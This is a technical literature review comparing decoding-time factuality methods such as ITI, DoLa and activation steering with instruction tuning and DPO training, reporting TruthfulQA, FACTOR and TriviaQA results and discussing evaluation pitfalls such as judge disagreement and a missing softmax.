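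Tian and colleagues call the experiment "not a comprehensive evaluation" and say only that the two approaches "may operate through complementary mechanisms". Even if the gains added exactly, that would be weak evidence of complementary mechanisms, since accuracy gains can also add when both methods carry the same information. The results suggest that DoLa can still help a 7-billion-parameter model after factuality training, but the gain is too small for this experiment to compare with DoLa's gain before training.

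### The missing combination with ITI

Tian and colleagues compared ITI with FactTune but did not apply it to the FactTune model, although ITI was the better decoding-time method on Llama-2:

| Precision, published version | SFT | SFT + ITI | SFT + DoLa | FactTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 69.6% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, medical | 60.0% | 53.8% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 68.7% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 88.0% |
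| Llama-2, medical | 62.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 80.9% |

ITI's gains on Llama-2 also appear in the preprint, at 5.9 points on biographies and 9.5 on medical questions. ITI is the only decoding method that improved Llama-2 in both versions, but Tian and colleagues never combined it with training.

Combining ITI with FactTune-FS would also have been a good test of the theory. Tian and colleagues labelled claims from the training answers with the FActScore checker and used these labels, rather than TruthfulQA, to find their ITI directions, shifting activations from the incorrect claims towards the correct ones. FactTune-FS learns from the same kind of labels, so ITI might mostly repeat what the model had already learned in training. If ITI had still added six points to the trained Llama-2, that would have been evidence that an activation shift can use these labels in a way that DPO does not.

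### ITI on instruction-tuned models

Li and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent in their original work on ITI, applying the method to LLaMA-7B and to two instruction-tuned models built from LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna. The comparison shows whether ITI still works after the weights change, although instruction tuning is not factuality training. They chose each model's heads and directions using half of TruthfulQA's questions, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

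Their main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" scores close to zero.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, repeated the comparison with a variant of ITI and added Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat. Truth Forest trains several probes for each attention head, constrains them to point in different directions, and combines them into one shift. It also records activations at a random point in each answer instead of at the end, because a model has to be truthful before its answer is complete. On LLaMA-7B, most of the improvement came from this second change, which raised the combined score from 36.7% to 50.2% when added to the multiple probes.

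The last column below compares each instruction-tuned model's gain with that of its base model, taking LLaMA as the base for Alpaca and Vicuna.

| Truthful × informative | Without | With | Gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI: LLaMA | 30.5% | 42.3% | +11.8 | – |
| ITI: Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | +32.6 | +20.8 |
| ITI: Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | +22.5 | +10.7 |
| Truth Forest: LLaMA | 29.6% | 50.2% | +20.6 | – |
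| Truth Forest: Alpaca | 40.7% | 70.5% | +29.8 | +9.2 |
| Truth Forest: Vicuna | 55.4% | 78.8% | +23.4 | +2.8 |
| Truth Forest: Llama 2 | 37.5% | 56.0% | +18.5 | – |
| Truth Forest: Llama 2-Chat | 58.6% | 76.7% | +18.1 | −0.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is "orthogonal" to instruction tuning, meaning that it improves a model whether or not the model has been instruction-tuned. This sense of "orthogonal" is unrelated to the geometric constraint on the probes. The Llama 2 results support that conclusion well, because instruction tuning and steering each raised the score by about 20 points and their combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the two. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

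The largest of these interactions is partly an artefact of an uncertain score for LLaMA-7B with ITI. Li and colleagues' comparison of directions reports 45.1% truthful answers. Their appendix, which prints the answers from a run with the same kind of split, reports 54.5% truthful and 93.3% informative, for a combined score of about 51%. With this combined score, the interactions shrink to about +12 for Alpaca and +2 for Vicuna, close to the Truth Forest results. The untreated models' scores also differ between the papers, with Alpaca scoring eight points higher in Truth Forest than in Li and colleagues' tests.

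The shifts also changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions more. Li and colleagues found that the KL divergence between predictions with and without ITI on ordinary web text was 0.27 for LLaMA, 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Truth Forest shows the same pattern, with 0.08 for Llama 2 and 0.22 for Llama 2-Chat. So the positive interactions might occur only because the shifts were effectively larger in the tuned models.

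The differences are smaller on multiple-choice scores. With ITI, the share of questions where the model gave the correct answer the highest probability rose by 3.1 points on LLaMA, 4.1 on Alpaca and 5.6 on Vicuna. Truth Forest's gains range from 3.2 to 5.6 points across all five models. An interaction of one or two points is well within the noise of an 817-question benchmark, so these scores are consistent with the decoding-time and training-time gains simply adding together.

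### What the extra truthful answers look like

The written answers suggest another reason for the large gains on instruction-tuned models. These models are presumably better at following the instruction in the prompt to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, so a shift towards hesitancy could raise their truthfulness scores more than those of other models.

Chen and colleagues print Llama 2-Chat's answers before and after applying Truth Forest. One group of TruthfulQA questions describes a little-known person who shares a first name with a celebrity and asks for the surname. According to the judge model, Truth Forest corrected 14 of these 23 answers. In at least ten of the 14, Llama 2-Chat switched from a wrong name to "I have no comment".

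In a related group of eight questions, the judge counted four answers as corrected, but none of them contains the fact the question asked for. Three are "I have no comment". The fourth answers a question that describes a film by the director Alexander Payne and asks for the rest of its title, "Citizen …". The correct title is *Citizen Ruth*. Llama 2-Chat first answered "Citizen Kane". After the intervention, it wrote that *Citizen Kane* is a classic film directed by Orson Welles, which is true but about the wrong film.

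These two groups are extreme, because their questions are traps and a 7-billion-parameter model may well not have learned the answers. Li and colleagues' examples from LLaMA include more useful corrections. For instance, when asked what a tin-foil hat does, LLaMA originally answered that the wearer would look like a Martian, and with ITI it answered that the hat would not block radio waves. Still, a good part of the combined gain on instruction-tuned models seems to come from declining to answer or making safe statements more often.

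The combined score only partly corrects for this. Dividing it by the truthfulness score gives the share of informative answers, which fell from 93% to 84% for Vicuna under ITI and from 92% to 75% for Llama 2 without instruction tuning under Truth Forest. Because of the second drop, the interaction for Llama 2-Chat depends on which score is used. Truth Forest raised truthfulness by 33.7 points on Llama 2 and 21.9 on Llama 2-Chat, an interaction of −11.8, compared with −0.4 on the combined score.

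Outside TruthfulQA the gains are much smaller. Li and colleagues applied the directions they had found on TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B and tested whether it gave the true answer to other questions a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. ITI raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Truth Forest gained only 0.4 points on Natural Questions. Neither paper reports this test for an instruction-tuned model, so we don't know how either method interacts with instruction tuning on ordinary factual questions.

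ITI's benefit also varies among newer models. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ITI changed Gemma-2-2B's combined score only slightly, from 48.6% to 47.5%, but raised a larger model's from 46.2% to 53.2%.

### ITI with example answers in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested a different pair of methods, ITI and few-shot prompting, with each alone, both together, and neither. Few-shot prompting puts example questions and answers in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, but like training it gives the model information about which answers are wanted. Both methods used the same 5% of TruthfulQA's questions.

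ITI alone raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, and the examples alone raised it to 49.5%. Together they raised it to 51.4%. ITI therefore added 13.0 points without the examples and 1.9 with them, an interaction of −11.1 points. The gains are also far from additive in log-odds, so the flattening of the probability curve can't explain the shortfall. One would expect this result if the examples and the ITI directions carried much the same information.

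Chen and colleagues repeated this test and found a smaller shortfall of 5.5 points for ITI. For Truth Forest, the interaction was +2.5 points, even though it used the same kind of data. However, the truthfulness percentages from their own few-shot runs are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests that they are based on only about 120 graded answers.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on truthful answers to the same 5% of questions. This raised its combined score to 36.1% and its truthfulness from 31.6% to 47.1%. They did not report results for the fine-tuned model with ITI, which would have completed a direct test of training and decoding together.

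### Steering on top of fine-tuning for truthfulness

Cui and Chen (2025) ran this kind of test in *Painless Activation Steering*, with a simpler form of steering than ITI. They record a model's activations on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, take the difference between the two means, and add it to the residual stream at one layer. Most of their experiments concern social bias, moral judgement and sycophancy, but the one with SFT uses multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. It compares Vicuna-7B with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA.

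SFT alone raised accuracy by 9 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 16. Cui and Chen tested three ways of building the steering vector: from the questions with all their answer options, from the questions with the answers the model chose, and from pairs of wrong and correct answers. Each cell in the table shows the gain over the original Vicuna, calculated by adding up their published differences.

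| Points above Vicuna-7B | Steering only | SFT only | Both | Full addition would give | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with all options | +31 | +9 | +36 | +40 | −4 |
| Questions with chosen answers | +23 | +9 | +23 | +32 | −9 |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | +24 | +9 | +24 | +33 | −9 |

With the second and third vectors, fine-tuning made no measurable difference once the model was steered, while steering still improved the fine-tuned model by 14 to 27 points. This is the clearest case of overlapping gains, which theory would attribute to both methods having learned from the same benchmark. The evidence is still not strong. If the published intervals are independent, the two interactions of −9 points have a margin of about ±8, and the one of −4 could easily be zero.

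There are also reasons to doubt that the experiment tests factual accuracy. Cui and Chen downloaded the fine-tuned model instead of training it, so it may already have seen some of their test questions. The most effective vector comes from questions with their lists of options, with none marked as true, so it may affect how the model handles multiple choice more than how it represents truth. When Cui and Chen removed the options and had two other models write their own answers, steering improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only one to three points.

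One of those models, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, was trained with DPO. Steering raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 12 to 16 points even when the prompt already contained ten worked examples. This shows that steering can help after DPO, but calculating how the two interact would require the same test on the model before DPO.

A steering vector estimated before fine-tuning may also remain useful afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from a well-behaved model and applied it to a version that had become dishonest after fine-tuning on poisoned data. That model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%. However, steering seems more likely to repair damage from bad training than to add to the benefit of good training, and honesty is not the same as factual accuracy.

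### Later work on DPO and decoding

No later published experiment appears to combine DPO for factuality with ITI or DoLa. Researchers have usually treated the two kinds of method as competitors or assumed that they would combine. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) describes its training method as compatible "in principle" with inference-time methods, but does not test them, on the grounds that they call the model several times. DoLa does not do this. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), which studies models that describe images, compares DoLa with several DPO methods but includes no combination of them.

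*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) comes closest in design. It applies a new decoding method to models trained by DPO with different values of β, and compares it with greedy decoding and with choosing the better of two samples. Varying β can show whether a decoding method only makes up for training that was too weak or too strong. The new method lost the least performance as β changed, but the experiment measured general preference scores, not factual accuracy.

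## Retests of decoding-time methods on instruction-tuned models

Researchers developed ITI and DoLa on early LLaMA models, which answered most TruthfulQA questions poorly. Sun puts DoLa's originally reported gains on these models at 12 to 17 points. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 26.9% to 40.8%. Many instruction-tuned models score higher than that with ordinary decoding. If training has already corrected the errors that a decoding-time method would correct, the method should add little.

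### Fifteen methods under one protocol

Sun's 2026 study is the broadest retest on instruction-tuned models. It covers 15 methods, five models (four instruction-tuned and one base) and three benchmarks, though not every combination. Most of the results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The model answered the questions with greedy decoding and again with each method. The score is the share of answers that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged both truthful and informative. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.1%.

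The protocol has six controls against false gains. Sun trained the main adapter on a different benchmark, HaluEval QA, so that it could not memorise TruthfulQA answers. Each method had to beat greedy decoding on the same questions, as well as simple changes to the sampling settings. Sun also used other judges, examined refusals and answer length separately, calculated confidence intervals and repeated some runs. In three runs on 100 questions, the greedy score ranged from 58% to 61%.

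The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens. TRACE-LD is a small trained network that corrects the model's logits. LoRA changes the weights, so it is strictly a training-time method, but Sun groups it with the learned adapters. In self-critique, the model reviews and rewrites its first answer. In chain of thought, it reasons in writing before it answers.

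| Family | Method | Questions | Greedy | With method | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sampling | Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 |
| Simple sampling | Top-p 0.5 | 100 | 59.0% | 61.0% | +2.0 |
| Earlier methods | DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 |
| Earlier methods | ITI, best of 4 strengths | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% | −2.0 |
| Earlier methods | Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% | −2.0 |
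| Learned adapters | TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% | −2.0 |
| Learned adapters | HiddenSteer | 200 | 56.5% | 52.5% | −4.0 |
| Learned adapters | LoRA | 100 | 59.0% | 49.0% | −10.0 |
| Deliberation | Self-critique | 817 | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
| Deliberation | Chain of thought | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 |

None of the earlier methods or learned adapters did better than sampling at a temperature of 0.3. All seven DoLa settings, which differ in the early layers they use, scored below greedy decoding. Sun gives no interval for these runs, but a comparison of TRACE-LD with greedy decoding on 200 questions had a margin of almost ten points either way. DoLa could therefore have a true gain of several points on this model, but a gain of 12 to 17 points would very probably have shown up.

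The ITI result is weaker evidence. It comes from only 100 questions, and Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, whereas ITI's developers chose 15. If both measure strength in standard deviations, Sun never tested ITI at the strength that worked best in the original experiments. Sun also reimplemented both DoLa and ITI.

Contrastive decoding raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but it lowered the share of informative answers from 69% to 61%, and fewer answers were both truthful and informative. In smaller runs that varied the contrast strength, the strongest setting reduced informative answers to 42% and did not make the model more truthful than weaker settings did. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious and does not improve its factual accuracy.

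Chain of thought produced a large gain, and longer answers don't seem to be the reason. A concise version scored 75.0% with answers averaging 245 characters, compared with 554 characters for greedy decoding. Explicit criticism also seems unnecessary, because asking the model only to rewrite its answer worked as well as asking it to critique the answer first. The wording of the prompt matters a lot, however. A prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker and examine common beliefs gained 19.1 points on the full benchmark, but it partly reveals what TruthfulQA tests.

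Sun reports no results for DoLa or ITI on the other two benchmarks. TRACE-LD lowered scores by 5.8 points on HaluEval QA (95% interval −9.2 to −2.4) and by 1.4 points on TriviaQA. Chain of thought raised TriviaQA scores by about 16 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 62.8%), 5.6 points for Llama-3-8B (from 75.6%), and 2 points for Llama-3.3-70B (from about 90%). Models with higher starting scores gained less, even as a share of their initial errors (43%, 23% and 20%, respectively). However, these are only three models, and Sun did not record the number of questions for Qwen.

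Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide much of the benefit of changing token probabilities, so that reasoning works better on the remaining errors. Sun acknowledges that the study doesn't test this explanation.

### The same answers under different judges

In an extended version of the study, Sun had Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra judge the stored answers and reran the original judge. The answers didn't change, so any difference in the judgments comes from the judge.

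| Judge | Greedy score | Change with TRACE-LD | Change with self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original run | 61.1% | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, second run | 63.2% | +1.0 | – |
| Qwen-235B | 50.6% | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | −2.3 | −3.9 |

TRACE-LD shows no clear gain under any judge, and all four intervals include zero. Self-critique's original gain becomes a loss under GPT-6 Astra, and both intervals exclude zero.

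The judges' scores differ mainly on long answers. Sun's script allowed 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision, and 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence. On the 408 revisions that were longer than the first answer, the original judge's scores showed a gain of 7.1 points and GPT-6 Astra's showed a loss of 7.4. On the 382 shorter revisions, no judge's scores showed a significant difference. A strict judge is more likely to mark a claim false in a longer answer because there are more claims to check, which may explain the reversal. Without human labels, Sun could not determine which judge was right.

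The results for DoLa, ITI and chain of thought depend on one judge. Sun did not re-judge the DoLa or ITI answers and could not recover the text of the chain-of-thought answers. The re-judging also makes it less clear how much room for improvement the model has, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct fails on 39% of the questions according to the original judge and 61% according to GPT-6 Astra.

### DoLa on ten base models

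If preference training alone explains DoLa's poor results on newer models, DoLa should still work on their base versions. Da Silva and colleagues tested this in 2025 on ten base models from seven families. They first found a problem in the original multiple-choice scores.

A tester scores a ready-made answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. DoLa's score for a token is the logarithm of the token's gain between layers, which becomes a log-probability only after a softmax normalises it. Chuang and colleagues, who developed DoLa, added up the raw scores without this step. According to Da Silva and colleagues, the raw scores were all positive, so every extra token increased an answer's total. For example, if a true answer had ten tokens that scored 1.0 each and a false answer had six that scored 1.5 each, the true answer would win by 10 to 9 only because it was longer. Normalised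 log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total.

The original paper reported that DoLa raised MC2, the share of probability on true answers, from 0.41 to 0.64 on LLaMA-7B. With the softmax, MC2 reached only 0.52, so about half of the gain came from leaving the softmax out. Da Silva and colleagues then reproduced the inflated score without DoLa by making the last layer's logits positive, adding a constant of 20 to each and again leaving out the softmax. This raised MC2 to 0.62, the same score they got for DoLa without the softmax.

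The next table gives the corrected scores in percent, first without DoLa and then with it. MC1 measures how often the correct answer ranks first. FACTOR tests whether the model gives the true continuation of a news text a higher probability than several false ones.

| Base model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
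| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 improved substantially on both benchmarks. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, and the other eight models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Qwen 2 7B's MC1 loss is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives the model a lower starting score, which would turn the loss into a gain of about two points.

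The comparison favours DoLa because the TruthfulQA columns use whichever settings gave each model its highest MC1. For seven of the ten models, including Llama 1, the best setting had no plausibility cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 0.1, Llama 1's MC1 was 25.5%, no better than without DoLa, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 32.0% to 29.1%. The cut-off probably lowers MC1 because the model is scoring answers that are already written. If the cut-off removes a single token of a true answer, the whole answer gets a probability near zero.

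None of these models had gone through preference training, so preference training alone can't explain why DoLa stopped working. Da Silva and colleagues looked for other causes without finding a clear one. They suspected that a late stage of pre-training on higher-quality text, which newer models often have, might make the probabilities of right and wrong answers rise together at a late layer. But published intermediate versions of OLMo already showed this pattern after 100 billion tokens, early in pre-training. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, didn't predict where DoLa would work.

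In a later paper, Sakai and colleagues still report large gains on newer base models. DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% on Mistral-7B, where Da Silva and colleagues found no change, and from 47.5% to 57.7% on Gemma-7B. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol, so the missing softmax may explain the disagreement. The smaller effects also agree better with *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), where the best layer-contrast settings produced a net gain of only two to four correct answers on 200 confident errors and 200 correct answers.

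### Chat models on which gains persist

Some decoding-time methods do improve chat models. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, tested one on Llama-2-chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their method, activation decoding, checks which words of the prompt point towards a candidate token. It reads the activations at each prompt position through the vocabulary head at a late layer, and measures how strongly each position predicts the token. For correct tokens, the signal tends to come from a few positions, while for wrong ones it is more evenly spread. The entropy E of this pattern is therefore usually lower for correct tokens, and the method adjusts each probability p to

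p′(token) ∝ p(token) · exp( −λE(token) )

where λ sets the strength. In log-odds, this adds λ(E_wrong − E_right), so it helps whenever the right token has the sharper pattern.

| Llama-2-chat | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.8% → 59.1% | 62.9% → 63.2% | 12.7% → 9.7% |
| 13B | 57.5% → 62.3% | 66.5% → 64.3% | 13.6% → 5.5% |
| 70B | 47.1% → 55.7% | 68.8% → 65.7% | 30.0% → 15.7% |

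Most of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from answering more questions. The two larger models became less truthful, but they declined to answer so much less often that the combined score rose. This helps an overcautious chat model, but it doesn't mean the model states fewer falsehoods.

The benefit on ordinary factual questions is smaller but easier to interpret. Activation decoding raised the share of exactly correct answers by 0.9 to 2.8 points across three models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. DoLa also improved all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the 70B model's combined score from 47.1% to 54.3% and its truthfulness from 68.8% to 71.8%. So DoLa can help a chat model, though usually by far less than first reported on LLaMA.

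ITI had less consistent effects in the same experiment. It lowered the 7B model's combined score by 3.3 points because the model declined to answer more often, but raised its TriviaQA accuracy by 2.1 points. The 13B and 70B models' scores hardly changed on any benchmark, which suggests that the shift Chen and colleagues used was too weak to affect the larger models' answers.

A more flexible activation shift produced a larger gain. Jiang, So and colleagues developed FLORAIN, which changes the heads of a single layer (*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, 2025). For each training question, it estimates a region of activation space that contains the true answers. It then trains a small function to move activations towards these regions. Unlike ITI's fixed shift, the change depends on the current activations.

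| Truthful × informative | No intervention | ITI | FLORAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 21.2% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Alpaca | 30.4% | 37.7% | 38.6% |
| Vicuna | 38.2% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 51.9% | 57.0% | 60.7% |

On Llama-2-chat-13B, FLORAIN raised truthfulness from 59.9% to 67.7%. The share of informative answers also rose, from about 87% to 90%, so the gain didn't come from more refusals. Adding 50 example answers to the prompt reduced FLORAIN's gain from 8.8 points to 5.2 and ITI's from 5.2 to 0.8, so the examples supplied some of the same information as the two methods.

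Jiang and colleagues trained FLORAIN on some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. It could have learned the style that true answers share in this benchmark, and they did not test it on other factual questions. Sun found such effects hard to isolate. An earlier TRACE-LD adapter, trained on data that included 27% of the test questions, gained 7.5 points, while the version trained on HaluEval lost 2.0. The difference suggests memorisation, but in a separate experiment with a simpler adapter, 27% overlap gave a slightly worse result than no overlap.

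Steering can have a larger effect when a model detects an error but doesn't correct it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, either alone or inside a routine task such as drafting a text. Qwen3.5-9B corrected 97.0% of the claims when they appeared alone, but only 52.3% when they were part of a task. Its internal signs of surprise at the false words were almost the same in both cases, so it seems to have detected the error each time. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between its activations in the two conditions and added it at a middle layer. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. The starting rate of zero suggests that they used only requests on which the model had failed.

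This is a large gain on a recent instruction-tuned model, but only for a narrow kind of error, in which the instruction to complete a task suppresses an answer the model already has. Steering restores that answer. The benchmark also contains only false claims, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

### Feature steering in a reasoning model

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, reports a negative result that shows how easily a change in behaviour can be mistaken for better factuality. Vicentino studied Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into many separate features. One feature distinguished known from unknown people and things with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary probes did about as well, scoring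 0.859 and 0.887.

Vicentino then tried to use these features to make the model decline when it didn't know an answer. Changing the best single feature had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing random ones, but it increased hallucination. Wrong answers about known subjects rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to zero, as judged by another model.

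The experiment also shows that a probe can detect whether a model knows something without giving a developer a way to improve its answers. Vicentino did not run the same intervention on the model before reasoning training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that training caused the failure.

### What is missing without an untrained model

Sun's study reports the decoding-time gain only after training, so it can't be used to calculate an interaction. It lists the Llama-3-8B base model but reports no DoLa or ITI score for it. Subtracting the original 13.9-point gain on LLaMA-7B from the one-point loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives −14.9 points, but that difference combines the effects of a newer model, a different judge, different code and instruction tuning.

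DoLa's lack of gain on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B is probably due mainly to the newer base model. Da Silva and colleagues found no gain before instruction tuning, and Sun found none afterwards. The two studies use different scores, but together they suggest that there was no DoLa gain for instruction tuning to remove. The FactTune experiment supports this, since DoLa did not improve Llama-2 before factuality training either.

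A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation. DoLa's original gain on LLaMA-7B is about 0.63 in log-odds. The same increase would take Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61.1% to about 75%, a gain of 13.5 points. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which starts at 76.1%, would gain more than nine points. This estimate is rough because it treats a benchmark average as a single question. But chain of thought raised the score by 12 points on the same questions where DoLa gained nothing, which also suggests that the model had room to improve.

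The benchmark may matter more. Instruction tuning may have taught newer models to avoid many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. DoLa may be unable to correct the errors that remain, even if it would still help on other factual questions. Sun's DoLa results cover only TruthfulQA, so they can't rule this out.

Two of the papers allow approximate before-and-after comparisons. The interactions below use unrounded scores where the papers give them.

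| Method and score | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain before | Gain after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthful × informative | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca | +5.4 | +7.3 | +1.9 |
| ITI, truthful × informative | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna | +5.4 | +11.0 | +5.7 |
| FLORAIN, truthful × informative | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca | +10.3 | +8.2 | −2.1 |
| FLORAIN, truthful × informative | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna | +10.3 | +14.2 | +3.9 |
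| Activation decoding, MC2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-chat-7B | +3.5 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| DoLa, MC2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-chat-7B | +1.2 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Some interactions are positive and others negative, and all are small enough to be noise on an 817-question benchmark. The ITI figures are also much lower than the +20.8 and +10.7 in the original ITI experiments with Alpaca and Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues' version of ITI changed the models' predictions only about a quarter as much, measured by KL divergence, which may explain part of the difference. For activation decoding, the base model's result is the best of several settings, which may exaggerate the loss after tuning.

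Instruction tuning affects different forms of steering differently. Da Silva and colleagues also tested two methods that extract a task, such as naming a country's capital, from example prompts and insert it into the model's activations. On average, function vectors, which add the average output of selected attention heads, worked better on instruction-tuned models than on base models. Task vectors, which replace a layer's activations, usually worked equally well or worse after tuning.

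## Measurements of what training leaves for a decoder to change

A decoding-time method works with the probabilities and activations that training produces. Several groups have compared these in base models and their trained versions. Most did not run ITI or DoLa on both versions, so their measurements can help explain an interaction but don't provide the four scores needed to calculate one.

### How training narrows the choice of next token

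Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy of the model's complete output for a given prompt and N is the output's length in tokens. A model that always chose among four equally probable tokens would have a branching factor of 4. The choice between Sydney at 62% and Canberra at 38% has a branching factor of 1.9, and a choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% has one of 1.2.

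Calculating H exactly would require every possible output, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 samples per prompt. Trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base versions, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. At the start of an output, the branching factor could be ten times lower, at 1.2 instead of 12. Training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

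SFT and preference training both lower the branching factor. On story writing, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a 25.6% reduction against 14.9% for SFT.

Much of this narrowing may concern the form of an answer rather than its facts. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write most of an answer, with a small instruction-tuned model supplying a single word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor. Yang and colleagues suggest that training steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write. The branching factor is also an average over every token, so it could fall because the phrasing became more predictable,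 even if a date in the answer remained uncertain.

A model with few plausible next tokens should be less sensitive to sampling settings. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, having the models write out their reasoning before answering. They compared a cautious setting, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, with a loose one that sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1.

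| Model | Cautious | Loose | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

The paper summarises the result as a change of typically less than 10% for trained models and up to 31% for base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't fit that summary, since it lost slightly more than the much larger Llama-3-70B base model. Both models had a branching factor of 1.31 on this test, so the branching factor may predict sensitivity better than whether a model is instruction-tuned.

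In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already found that the choice of decoding method matters less after training. They ran 14 methods on Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, using the best settings for each method and dataset. The table gives the standard deviation of the 14 scores as a percentage of their mean.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B-Chat |
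|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | 25.8% | 9.1% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.1% | 6.3% | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| Open-ended news text | 28.8% | 8.8% | 16.0% | 6.0% |

The chat models were more confident. On GSM8K, the entropy of the 7B model's predictions fell from 1.05 before training to 0.27 afterwards. Shi and colleagues also found that the chat model repeated itself much less, so decoding methods designed to prevent repetition had less to correct. Training and decoding clearly fix the same fault here, though not a factual one.

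### Why sampling settings are a poor guide to ITI and DoLa

Temperature and top-p affect how a model chooses a token from scores it has already computed. Temperature can't change which token ranks first, and top-p can only remove tokens from the bottom of the ranking. ITI and DoLa change the scores themselves, so a large enough change can put a different token first even when the model is confident. The exam results also measure how much random choices harm a model, whereas ITI and DoLa are meant to improve on its first choice.

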